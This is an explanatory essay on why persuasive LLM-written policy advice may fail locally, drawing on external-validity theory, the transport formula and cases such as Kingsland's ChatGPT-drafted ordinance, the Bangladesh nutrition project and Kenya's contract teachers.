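# Why persuasive AI policy recommendations may fail in real institutions

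## What a policy recommendation claims, and where it can go wrong

A policy recommendation is advice that a named body should take a stated action because it will produce a stated result. Civil servants, consultants and academics have long written such advice, and large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly do too. LLMs' recommendations are often clear, well argued and convincing, but it is harder to tell whether they will work in the particular city, ministry or agency that has to carry them out. People's record of copying policies from one place to another gives some reason for caution.

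In an invented example, 12% of pupils in one city miss more than a tenth of the school year, and the mayor's office asks an LLM what to do. A minute later the office has a six-page memo that recommends copying a programme from another city, where schools text parents every week with the number of days their child has missed. The memo cites a study, prices the software and includes a timetable, and everyone at the meeting likes it.

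The study behind the memo is a randomised trial: the researchers randomly chose half the families to get the texts, and the other half got none. Only chance separated the two groups, so if their attendance later differs by more than luck would explain, the texts caused the difference. At the end of the year, 15% of the pupils in texted families had missed more than a tenth of school, compared with 20% of the others. That gap is the treatment effect, the difference a programme makes to an outcome compared with not having it.

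The programme cut serious absence by five percentage points (20 minus 15), which can also be reported as a cut of a quarter (five out of twenty). Both figures are accurate for the trial, but they give the mayor different forecasts, because cutting 12% by five points leaves 7%, while cutting it by a quarter leaves 9%. The trial alone cannot show which forecast will hold, if either does. Researchers who want to compare outcomes measured on different scales often use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out an outcome is. If yearly absences have an SD of ten days and the texts lower the average by one day, the effect is 0.1 SD.

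A study has internal validity when its comparison is sound, so that the effect it reports is real for the people in it. It has external validity when the result holds in another setting. Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, explains the difference with two questions from Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. A policymaker can use a trial to answer "did it work there?" but needs to know "will it work here?"

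### The claims inside a recommendation

The memo contains one piece of advice, but the advice is good only if five claims are true:

1. The diagnosis is right. Children in this city miss school partly because their parents do not realise how many days they have missed.
2. The programme caused the result where researchers tried it.
3. The mechanism, meaning the chain of steps by which the programme produces its effect, will work here. Parents will read the texts, believe them and be able to get the child to school.
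4. The implementer, the organisation that carries the programme out, can and will deliver it. The school district records absences promptly, has working phone numbers and employs somebody whose job it is to send the messages.
5. The result is worth its cost, and the people affected regard the programme as legitimate.

The trial is direct evidence for only one of these claims, the one about cause. A memo can therefore diagnose the problem correctly, accurately cite a faultless trial, and still be wrong about everything else. Suppose parents in the city do underestimate absences, but many leave for early shifts before their children wake up, so they can do little about the problem even when they learn of it. The district also records absences two weeks late. Last year it used text messages to threaten families with fines, and parents now resent anything sent from that number. A reader would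 not find these problems in the published trial, because they did not occur where it was run.

The same gap mattered in a real decision in Rwanda. *The Generalizability Puzzle*, an article by Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2013 request from Rwanda's president for evidence the country could use. Both worked at J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that specialises in randomised trials. One programme that stood out, in Kenya, showed eighth-grade pupils a ten-minute video and figures on how much more common HIV is among older men. Over the next year, the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by an older man fell by more than 60%. Rwanda had the underlying problem too. Many sexually active teenage girls there had partners at least five years older, and older men were more likely to carry the virus.

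A two-week survey then found that most Rwandan girls already knew older men were riskier, but overestimated how common HIV was overall. Of the students surveyed, 42% thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the rate for men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%. Accurate figures might therefore have increased sexual activity by making all sex seem safer. J-PAL did not recommend the programme, though Bates and Glennerster say they cannot rule out that it would have worked.

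Their article turns this reasoning into four questions, about the theory behind a programme, the local conditions (philosophers call the necessary ones "support factors"), the evidence for the behaviour the programme relies on, and the implementer's ability to deliver it. In its version, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (2024) asks whether the problem and its underlying cause are similar in the two places, which is the diagnosis claim. A recommendation also makes claims about cost and legitimacy.

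### How policymakers use LLMs

In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. They see a use for LLMs in all four.

Collection means finding material. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, used an LLM to look at how other states protect the data they hold, then introduced a bill based on California's. Priestley also contacted a digital-rights group about it and has another person check such work. For interpretation, *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) describes an LLM tool that picks out themes from large bodies of public discussion. Eleven experienced policy researchers tried it on climate change and on children's use of social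 media. Synthesis combines many documents into a first overview that experts can then question.

Fourie and colleagues think LLMs are perhaps most capable at drafting. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which an LLM wrote a strategy for reducing violent crime, simulated stakeholders criticised it, and the LLM revised it over several rounds. The result was more detailed and closer to the evidence than a strategy written from a single request. RAND's researchers still considered such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

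These uses are now common. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Six in ten use AI at least daily, 42% use it for background research, and 40% use it for writing and editing. The share who said that AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%. This last figure matters more here than the one for writing, because an official who asks an LLM to polish a memo has already decided what to recommend. An official who asks it for the options may never hear about the early shifts, and the finished draft will read just as smoothly without them.

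### Three kinds of failure

People who complain that AI gives bad policy advice may mean that the advice contains false facts, that it applies true facts to the wrong setting, or that somebody carried out good advice badly. All three problems occurred in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people.

In December 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT a set of data centre rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The council passed the ordinance 3-0 the following March, after one member said that whoever put it together had done "really good work". The ordinance confined large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without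 sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes in its summary of the investigation. A rule like this may be sensible in a city that has such a zone, so the failure here is that it didn't fit Kingsland.

The false fact was in a separate water ordinance that ChatGPT also drafted. It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge. The council had also voted on the data centre rules without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that one may not have been necessary. The people running the process were responsible for that lapse, which would have undermined a flawless text just as easily. In May the city proposed a 90-day suspension. Its notice, quoted in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), mentioned both the fit with local zoning and the missed procedure.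 Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council later rescinded the ordinance. Spell was using a free account, which limits the choice of models, so the case is weak evidence about what the best systems can do and better evidence of how a draft gets through a busy city hall.

Each kind of failure needs its own check. Looking up the sources will catch an invented figure, but not a true finding applied in the wrong place. In 2015, Zimbabwe's government introduced a new HIV treatment nationwide, backed by randomised trials and a World Health Organization recommendation, and patients soon began abandoning it in large numbers. Williams explains that one of the drugs, efavirenz, can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe. Fact-checking the trials would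 not have revealed this problem, because their findings were accurate.

When a policy fails because it was delivered badly, people can easily conclude that the idea behind it was wrong. Bates and Glennerster discuss a trial in rural India in which 39% of children were fully immunised in communities where regular vaccination camps offered small gifts of lentils and metal plates, against 6% in comparison communities. Sierra Leone was considering fortified food as the incentive. They argue that if clinics there could not manage to hand out the food, this would not show that Sierra Leonean parents respond differently to incentives, because the trial's central finding would not have been tested.

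A policy's outcome often does not show why it failed. The Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit poor first-time mothers, did well in three American trials. Britain adopted it, and it was running at 132 sites by the time a British trial found no effect, according to Apolitical's *The replication puzzle*. That result could mean that the program's mechanism does not work in Britain, or that it does but was delivered poorly.

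### What AI changes

No AI was involved in the Zimbabwean decision. Human experts also cite false claims, apply sound findings in the wrong country and leave before the difficult part starts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". The economist Markus Goldstein, quoted on a World Bank blog, says policymakers know their own context well and usually adapt a programme rather than copy it. AI advice should therefore be compared with the advice officials would otherwise have had, since showing that it can fail is not enough. By that comparison, AI changes at least four things.

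One problem is that fluent writing can hide hasty thinking. Readers have long treated clumsy writing as a rough sign of haste, but an LLM can produce polished text even when the thinking behind it is hasty. Fourie and colleagues note that errors are hard to detect in confident, plausible text. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, worries in McQue's article that policymakers may be "seduced" by speed and polish. At a demonstration for US Department of Transportation staff, the presenter had Google's Gemini produce a proposed regulation from a few keywords. The output looked like a real proposed regulation, but one staff member told ProPublica that it seemed to lack the regulatory text.

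The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes and that the aim was "good enough" rather than very good. "We're flooding the zone," he added. When drafts took months, somebody had to learn the subject and talk to the people who would apply the rule. Drafts now arrive faster, and the department has fewer people to read them after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

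The last change is distance from the local setting, which LLMs can increase or reduce. Fourie and colleagues point out that what is absent from an LLM's training text is largely absent from its output, and that LLMs perform worse for countries and communities that the text under-represents. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that some public employees use AI output without "adapting it to their local context". But Zimbabwean scientists had published their work on the genetic variant and efavirenz by 2008, seven years before the rollout, and an LLM told to search the local medical literature might well have found what the international experts overlooked. A better model with better search reduces the distance when someone has written the relevant fact down, but it helps much less with what only the water superintendent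 knows, or with what Rwandan girls believed before anyone had asked them.

Few governments have enacted an AI-designed policy and then measured whether it worked, so it is hard to say how these changes balance out in practice. The OECD (2025) reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found many initiatives still at the pilot stage. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists weak measurement of results among the common problems. The review is only indirect evidence, because it covers all kinds of government AI, including chatbots that answer citizens' queries. An evaluator who wanted to compare AI-written ordinances with ordinary ones would also have trouble finding out which ones AI wrote. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted one of the first known AI-written ordinances in 2023, but few officials since then have volunteered that an AI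 helped write a law. Transformer's reporter sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot transcripts. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful supplied screenshots of a few sessions. Only Kingsland handed over a full history.

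## When a cause that worked in one place will work in another

The clearest thinking about when a borrowed policy will work predates LLMs. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie wrote a practical guide to getting from "it worked there" to "it will work here". Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists, formulated the problem mathematically, which makes it easier to see exactly what an adviser has to know about the new place.

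### Causal roles and support factors

Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, distinguish the truth of a trial's result from its relevance. A policymaker who knew every true fact would still have to decide which ones mattered. Even if it is true that weekly texts to parents improved attendance in one city, that is a reason to expect better attendance in a second city only under two conditions. Texts must be able to play the same causal role there, which means producing the result through the same kind of steps. The support factors must also be present, such as parents who are at home in the morning.

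Almost no policy works on its own. The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a typical cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce an effect, though another set might produce it too. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and the room contains oxygen. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) builds on Mackie's idea with the example of someone choosing a magnet to lift an object in a driveway. Centuries of research support the claim that magnets lift things, yet a desk magnet cannot lift a matchstick, because wood isn't magnetic. It can lift a pin but not a car, because gravity pulls the car down more strongly than the magnet pulls it up. An industrial magnet might be strong enough to lift the car, but fail if someone has put the magnet's heavy packing case in the boot.

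Policymakers are most likely to forget the packing case in the example, which represents the changes that carrying out a policy makes to its setting. Cartwright and Stegenga therefore want officials to judge a policy as their own staff would actually implement it. They recommend building a causal model, which can be rough, that lists the causes that will be at work in the new setting, including any the policy introduces, and gives a rule for how they combine. Officials who skip this step are still "betting on a causal model" when they choose a policy, but they haven't examined it.

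Hardie and Cartwright call the search for support factors "horizontal search". It starts from how the programme worked, because different mechanisms need different kinds of support. Suppose that security cameras reduced car theft in one town's car parks. If they worked by scaring thieves off, the next town should put its cameras where everyone can see them. If they worked by helping police catch thieves in the act, the next town should hide its cameras, and it will also need enough police officers nearby to make an arrest. Officials can't choose between the two just from knowing the percentage by which theft fell. Hardie and Cartwright also suggest a premortem, in which officials imagine that the policy has already failed and ask how it happened. They see it mainly as a way to keep people from avoiding questions that are likely to have unwelcome answers.

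Support factors usually vary from one household to the next, so a trial's result is an average over the households that took part. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, conclude that few social policy studies will find an effect of the same size as a later programme produces elsewhere. The direction of the effect can also change. For example, accurate HIV figures could have made Rwandan girls more or less cautious on average, depending on how many of them already overestimated the risk.

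Some causal relationships also stop holding when a government tries to use them. *Making your policy work for you*, a British Ecological Society report of a lecture by Cartwright, gives inflation as an example. Rising prices can lead businesses to expand and hire, but businesses that know the government is pushing prices up on purpose have no reason to respond the same way.

### Finding the right description of the cause

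A full list of support factors will not help much if the memo misdescribes the cause. Hardie and Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report, India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* dates the Bank's first loan for the programme, $32 million, to April 1980. Community workers weighed young children, gave extra food to the malnourished ones, and taught mothers how to feed their families better with what they already had. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counts it among the very few programmes anywhere that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period.

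We can accurately describe the programme as teaching mothers about nutrition or, more generally, as teaching the people who decide what children eat. If mothers in Tamil Nadu make those decisions, both descriptions refer to the same people, and no study done there can show which description matters. The descriptions refer to different people in a place where somebody else hands out the food. Rol and Cartwright point out that in Mayfair, a wealthy part of London, the person to teach would probably be the nanny. Hardie and Cartwright call the move from the narrow description to the general one "vertical search", because the adviser climbs to a more general level before coming back down to a particular place.

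A causal principle can be too general to act on. "Give families better information" applies to Tamil Nadu, Bangladesh and Mayfair, but a fieldworker can't tell from it whom to inform. Rol and Cartwright compare this to burning and rusting, which are both forms of oxidation. Someone who knows only that a thing will oxidise can't tell whether to expect ashes or rust. Cartwright's lecture gives a more useful version, that better knowledge improves a child's nutrition when it reaches people who control what food the household gets, control who eats it, and put the child's interests first in both. In some families no single person meets all three conditions.

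No procedure reliably finds the right level of description. Hardie and Cartwright admit that their tips "do not have much theoretical status" and that these explanations often look simple with hindsight. Rol and Cartwright accept that some programmes may work for reasons so local that no general description fits. After a failure, a clever analyst can nearly always find a description under which the two places differed. A description deserves more trust if it predicts something beforehand, for example that teaching mothers will do more good in households where they control the food.

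### What went wrong in Bangladesh

In May 1995 the World Bank agreed to fund a $67 million project in Bangladesh based on the Tamil Nadu design. Roughly two-thirds of the country's young children were underweight. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), a Bank study ten years before the project had called malnutrition there "essentially a poverty and rural employment generation problem". The document justifying the new project blamed feeding habits at least as much as poverty.

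Bangladesh's finance ministry and several donors had doubts, and British officials wanted to understand malnutrition in the country better before anyone designed a large programme. Bank staff responded with a question-and-answer document, a video, a series of presentations and software that projected the benefits, and they sent key officials to see the work in Tamil Nadu. The ministry withdrew its objections after the Bank cut the project from 70 sub-districts to 40. UNICEF had commissioned some background studies, but the evaluators could not tell whether these influenced the design. The charity Save the Children later accused the Bank of taking a "blueprint approach", and the evaluators saw good reasons to agree. They counted 35 references to mothers in the Bank's main planning document, but only one to husbands and one to mothers-in-law.

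A second evaluation, the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005), uses national survey data to show how much Bangladeshi women decided for themselves.

| | Married women | Those living with a mother-in-law |
|---|---|---|
| Alone decides about her own and her children's health | about 20% | about 10% |
| Alone decides what to cook | about 67% | 42% |
| Decides on daily purchases (male-headed households) | 17% | 10% |
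| Can visit the health centre alone or with her children | 52% | 39% |

Men did the shopping, so a woman who decided what to cook was still choosing from what her husband had brought home. The figures support the complaint that the project taught too few members of the family. Rol and Cartwright write that mothers-in-law usually control how Bangladeshi families share out food, and Hardie and Cartwright write that the mother-in-law runs the family. But 42% of the women who lived with a mother-in-law decided on their own what to cook. Deciding what to cook is different from deciding who eats it, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes the philosophers' claims. It also covered only Bangladesh, so it cannot show that mothers in Tamil Nadu had more control.

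Hardie and Cartwright write that "Nothing happened", which is a slight overstatement. Halfway through the project, the World Bank's evaluators found that children in project areas measured just over 0.1 standard deviations better than similar children elsewhere. They estimated that the project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5%, while its targets were a 40% cut in severe malnutrition and a 25% cut in moderate malnutrition. By the end, the differences were smaller, and most were not statistically significant.

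The evaluators then examined each step the designers had counted on. The project had to aim its advice at the right people, who had to turn up, learn something, and act on it, and the new habits had to make children healthier. Attendance was good, with more than 90% of children coming to be weighed at least sometimes. These attendance figures and encouraging data from the project's own monitoring system may have done some harm, because they helped persuade the Bank to start preparing a nationwide version before the results of the midterm study were available.

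Delivery went badly after that first step. More than a third of the mothers whose children were receiving extra food had never discussed nutrition with a worker or attended a meeting about it. About 70% of the children who qualified for extra food did not get any, while over 40% of those enrolled were not malnourished. One reason was that workers had to enrol any child whose growth had slowed, which happens to many healthy children. A similar rule used in Tamil Nadu would have qualified 37% of a group of well-off American children. Workers also struggled to apply the rules. The evaluators showed ten of them four growth charts, and none recognised the chart of the child who was growing normally.

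Women in the project areas did learn from it. For example, 63% of them knew that a newborn should have the mother's first milk, compared with 52% elsewhere. But many could not use what they had learned. The World Bank's project assessment reports that 94% of women in project areas knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but 53% managed to do so. Women with farm work, young children or very little money had the most difficulty. In interviews, women said they could not afford to eat more, and some said their families objected to their resting.

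Meanwhile, food was getting cheaper for everybody. Bangladesh's rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, and after inflation the price of rice fell by 14% from the early to the late 1990s and by another 15% by 2002. Children outside the project areas became better nourished too, which reduced the difference that could be credited to the project. The World Bank's evaluators estimated that by the end the project was spending $4,095 for each life it saved, and that buying rice for families with children would have cost $2,223 per life saved.

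The evaluators did not treat the mother-in-law as the main cause of the weak results. Their project assessment attributes them mainly to poor implementation, especially the training of workers, and to mothers' lack of resources. Their impact study does list the project's neglect of husbands and mothers-in-law as a missing link in the design, along with its focus on weight gained during pregnancy, when a woman's weight beforehand matters more. In *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, the journal version of this work, White and Masset (2007) again stress bad targeting and the gap between what women knew and what they did.

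These explanations call for different repairs, such as teaching mothers-in-law, training the Bank's workers better, or handing out rice. A direct test of the mother-in-law explanation would compare the project's effect on children in households where the mother controlled the food with its effect on children in other households. Nearly every explanation involves a missing support factor, so the case fits Hardie and Cartwright's theory whichever explanation is right. That makes it a good illustration of the theory but a fairly weak test of it, and it doesn't prove that asking who shares out the food would have rescued the project.

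### Smaller classes in California

Reading scores rose in Tennessee when schools made classes smaller, and California then adopted the same policy. According to Hardie and Cartwright, the policy failed in California because the state introduced it very quickly and on a large scale. Smaller classes need more teachers, so California's schools had to recruit people with less experience or training. The schools also needed more classrooms, and took the space from activities that had been helping children, including with their reading.

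Californian children may have responded to small classes just as children in Tennessee did. But the policy itself lowered the quality of the teaching and changed the rest of the school day. A careful comparison of the two states' pupils would have missed this, because there was no shortage of teachers until the policy created one. Hardie and Cartwright give no figures for how much of the benefit the weaker teaching cancelled out. Their example shows how a tested policy can undermine itself, but not how often that happens.

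### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on applying results from one place to another consists mostly of warnings. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because warnings make them sound prudent and stated assumptions invite attack. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to write the assumptions down and work out which would justify using a result elsewhere.

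Their tool is the selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects with marks wherever two populations may differ. For a simplified version of the nutrition programme, it could look like this:

S → Z → Y ← X

X is whether a family receives counselling, Z is whether the mother controls the food, and Y is whether the child is adequately nourished. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. S is a selection node, which Pearl and Bareinboim draw as a small square. Its arrow to Z means that whatever determines who controls the food may differ between the study site and the place where the policy is proposed.

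No selection node points at Y, and that gap is an assumption too. It means that the process that turns counselling into well-nourished children is the same in both places, once one takes account of who controls the food. Anyone who accepts the diagram can calculate what the programme will do in the new place:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is a probability in the study population, and P* is a probability in the target population, where someone is thinking of using the policy.
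- y is the outcome, in this case that a child is adequately nourished.
- do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as researchers do in a trial. This is different from observing families who chose counselling for themselves, since they may already be unusually careful about food.
- z is the type of household, and the upright bar means "given".
- P(y|do(x), z) is therefore the probability, in the study, that a child in a household of type z is adequately nourished when researchers set the treatment to x.
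- P*(z) is the share of households in the target population that are of type z.
- Σ_z means that one does the multiplication for every type of household and adds up the results.

To predict the effect in the new place, researchers average the trial's results for each type of household, weighting each by how common that type is there. An ordinary survey can supply the weights, so nobody has to repeat the experiment.

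Here is an example with invented numbers. In households where the mother controls the food, 50% of children are adequately nourished without counselling and 62% with it, an effect of 12 percentage points. In all other households, the figure is 50% with or without counselling. In a target country where mothers control the food in 80% of households, counselling will raise the share of adequately nourished children from 50% to 59.6% (0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 50), an effect of 9.6 points.

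In a second country, mothers control the food in only 20% of households. The same calculation gives 0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 50, or 52.4%, so the effect is 2.4 points. If the trial took place somewhere like the first country, its published average effect would be 9.6 points. A memo that quoted this average to the second country's government would overstate the benefit fourfold, even if every number in the memo were correct.

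The calculation requires a separate result for each type of household, so it is impossible if the researchers did not report results by type or if the trial left one type out.

Someone also has to choose the right z to adjust for. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results an analyst wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age changes how people respond, the analyst should reweight by age. But suppose researchers in both cities recorded language skill instead of age, and the scores differ between the cities. Language skill tends to rise with age but has no effect on the outcome. If the scores differ because New Yorkers pick up language younger, and the cities' ages are the same, the analyst should leave the Los Angeles result alone. If they differ because the cities' ages differ, leaving it alone could be a mistake. The scores look the same in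 both cases, so the analyst can't tell which is true by collecting more of them.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) derives three different formulas from three such diagrams. It also criticises the common practice of pooling many studies into one weighted average, which Pearl describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". When an AI-written memo reports the average effect across thirty trials, the reader still needs to know how those thirty places differ from the place where the policy would be used, just as they would with a single trial.

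Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the programme itself. Suppose that in the trial a trained local woman visited every mother each week. In the country where mothers control the food in 80% of households, the government cannot hire that many people, so it has nurses give a ten-minute talk at the clinic instead. The formula still gives 9.6 points because the mix of households has not changed, but the 12-point effect it uses came from the weekly visits. If the talk achieves only 3 points in households where the mother controls the food, the real effect is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points.

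In the diagram, a selection node now points at Y, because a different process connects the programme to the outcome. The analyst needs P*(y|do(x), z), the effect of the new version in the new place, and the trial contains no data on it. The result of 2.4 points is the same as in the second country, where the delivery was fine but the households were different, so an official who saw only the final figure could not tell the two failures apart. Changes like this are common. In one well-known example, a Kenyan scheme to hire contract teachers worked when a charity ran it but not when the government did.

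A change in delivery does less damage if it affects only an early step that somebody can measure. Suppose the government keeps the weekly sessions but holds them at the clinic, and only half the mothers come. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when z is a step between the treatment and the outcome, such as attending the sessions, the weights should be P*(z|x), the share of people in the target population who reach that step when offered the programme. The effect would then be half of 9.6, or 4.8 points, provided the mothers who come respond as the trial's mothers did. A pilot could count attendance within weeks, long before anyone could measure a difference in the children.

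### Knowing enough to draw the diagram

Whether a result carries over depends on where the selection nodes go, and a trial in one place cannot show where to put them. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst already knows which mechanisms the two populations share, and they acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. To be completely safe, an analyst could attach a selection node to every variable, but then nothing learned in the study would carry over.

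The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of problem the "extrapolator's circle". To justify using a result in a new place, one must know that the place is similar in the ways that matter, but somebody who knew the place that well might not need the original study. The surest way to learn whether teaching mothers would improve children's nutrition in Bangladesh was to teach some mothers there and measure their children's nutrition, but using evidence from elsewhere was supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

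The circle is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because learning about one step takes much less work than learning the whole effect. Steel proposes comparing the two places at the steps where they are most likely to differ. J-PAL decided against the HIV programme in Rwanda because of a two-week survey that covered a single step, what girls already believed. In Bangladesh, fieldworkers and local women told the evaluators that the project should have reached more family members, and the designers could have asked them about this ten years earlier.

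However, local knowledge that is easy to get is more useful for raising doubts about a policy than for showing that it will work, because one broken step is enough to spoil a programme. Cartwright and Stegenga compare the argument for a policy to a towing chain and warn that "Rigour isn't contagious from link to link". An excellent trial in Tamil Nadu cannot make up for a guess about Bangladeshi kitchens, and a good survey of the kitchens would not have revealed that the workers could not read a growth chart.

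Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out that calling a result "not transportable" in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense means only that no exact formula exists. An analyst can often still give a range. Suppose officials are confident that the ten-minute talk does no harm and works no better than weekly visits. Its effect where mothers control the food is then between 0 and 12 points, and the overall effect in the first country is between 0 and 9.6. If a small pilot shows that the talk has an effect of at least 3 points in those households, the bottom of the overall range rises to 2.4. A government that considers the programme worthwhile at 2 points can then go ahead without knowing the exact effect.

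Felekis and colleagues calculate such ranges for much more complicated cases, including some with no data from the target population. The analyst supplies a trusted causal model of the study population and states how far the mechanisms in the new place could differ from it. An algorithm then looks for the translation between the two models with the smallest worst-case error, and the remaining error determines the range's width. In tests on simulated data and one real ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true answer when the analyst had allowed for a large enough difference, but some were too wide to be useful. When the analyst could also specify the direction of the difference, the ranges were often several times narrower.

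This is progress on the narrow question of what to do when the formula fails. The reasoning is still circular, though, because the analyst has to decide how different the new place could be. If the limit is too small, the range will look reassuringly narrow but may not contain the true value. The tests also did not involve a social programme, where places often differ in ways that nobody thought to include in the model.

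### What an adviser trained on text is missing

The transport formula shows what an LLM brings to a policy question and what it lacks. An LLM has learned from much published research, so it is likely to be useful for the part that comes from the trial, P(y|do(x), z), at least when the researchers reported results for different kinds of household. It can also help with horizontal and vertical search. If asked for a premortem of the Bangladesh project, an LLM could quickly list, at almost no cost, people other than the mother who might control a child's food.

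P*(z) describes one place at one time. Sometimes the figures are already on record, as they were for who shopped and who cooked in Bangladesh. For a single town or school district, there may be no figure until someone collects one, and an LLM may supply a plausible guess instead. Even an LLM that is good at forecasting trial results will go wrong here, because a correct forecast gives the average over the trial's households rather than over those in the target place.

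The other missing information is where the selection nodes belong, meaning how this place or this version of the programme differs from the one in the study. These differences are often harder to look up than P*(z). No document recorded how well Bangladesh's nutrition workers read growth charts until an evaluator tested ten of them on four charts. California could not have looked up the quality of teachers it had not yet hired, though it could have estimated how many it would need.

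To find out what share of parents are at home when their children leave for school, the mayor's office in the invented city from earlier could add a question to a form families already fill in. It could learn about the two-week delay in recording absences by phoning the school district. If it gave both facts to the LLM and asked again, the second memo might well recommend something else.

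## Policies that lost their effect when scaled up or copied

Kenya's contract-teacher scheme lost its effect under a new implementer. The loss was unusually well measured because researchers arranged for a charity and the government to run the same programme at the same time.

### One contract, two organisations

In early 2011 Kenya's education ministry reported that its primary schools needed 61,000 more teachers to have one for every 40 pupils. Qualified graduates were waiting for permanent posts, which paid $261 a month on average, but the ministry had frozen hiring. A cheaper alternative is to hire contract teachers, who have the same training but work on fixed-term contracts for much less pay and without a civil servant's job security. In theory, hiring them should make classes smaller, and they should work harder because they can lose their jobs.

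An adviser who recommended contract teachers to the Kenyan government in 2009 could have cited good evidence from several trials, including one in Kenya. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) describes a charity in urban India that hired young women to tutor children who had fallen behind, which raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations (SD). In Andhra Pradesh, India, one extra contract teacher per school raised scores by 0.15 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in language. In western Kenya, where a charity managed the contract teachers, their pupils scored 0.21 SD higher than pupils taught by civil servants.

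The government announced a national programme that year, and researchers built a trial into its pilot phase. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports on 192 government schools with crowded classes in all eight provinces. The researchers put the schools into groups of three with similar test scores, class sizes and staffing, then drew coloured balls from bags to assign the schools in each group. One school got no extra teacher, one got a contract teacher managed by the ministry, and one got a contract teacher managed by World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity.

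This design isolates the effect of the implementing organisation. Teachers in both arms needed the same certificate, could earn the same pay, worked during the same 17 months and had contracts with their schools. The same staff tested all the pupils. World Vision had no track record of managing schools or employing teachers, so it did not have a specialist's advantage. Since the draw decided which organisation was in charge of each school, the researchers could attribute a difference in results to what the organisation did or how people responded to it.

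By the end, pupils in World Vision's schools scored 0.18 SD higher than pupils in schools with no extra teacher. In the ministry's schools the effect was 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures depend on an adjustment. In the raw scores, the effects were nearly the same, at 0.15 SD for World Vision and 0.12 SD for the ministry. But the ministry's schools were about 0.1 SD ahead of World Vision's before the programme started, so their pupils had made less progress to reach a similar level. Bold and colleagues checked for interference with the draw and for faulty tests, and concluded that the imbalance was due to chance. Adjusting for it is normal practice, but the adjusted gap is between 0.16 and 0.20 SD depending on the method, and it is significant at the 5% level under only one of the two methods. The result is good evidence from one trial, but it is not settled.

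### How the ministry's version failed

The reasons the ministry's teachers achieved so little are harder to establish, because the experiment did not randomly assign late pay or union hostility. The researchers interviewed 111 of the contract teachers afterwards, compared the two arms, and checked which differences were associated with slower progress by pupils.

| | World Vision | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
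| Average delay in paying salaries | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers present when researchers visited | 73% | 63% |
| Teachers who were friends or relatives of school staff or committee members | 37% | 67% |
| Teachers who said the union represented their interests | 15% | 38% |

Pupils taught by a friend or relative of the staff did no worse than others, although the ministry's hiring looks suspicious. Each extra month of delay in pay was associated with a loss of about 0.06 SD in pupils' progress, so the ministry's extra month of delay could account for roughly a third of the gap. The difference in attendance could be due to chance.

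The national teachers' union became involved in October 2010, four months after the pilot teachers started work. Under political pressure, the ministry went ahead with the national programme without waiting for the pilot's results and hired 18,000 contract teachers. The union sued, organised protests that ended in a national strike, and demanded permanent jobs at union wages. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent.

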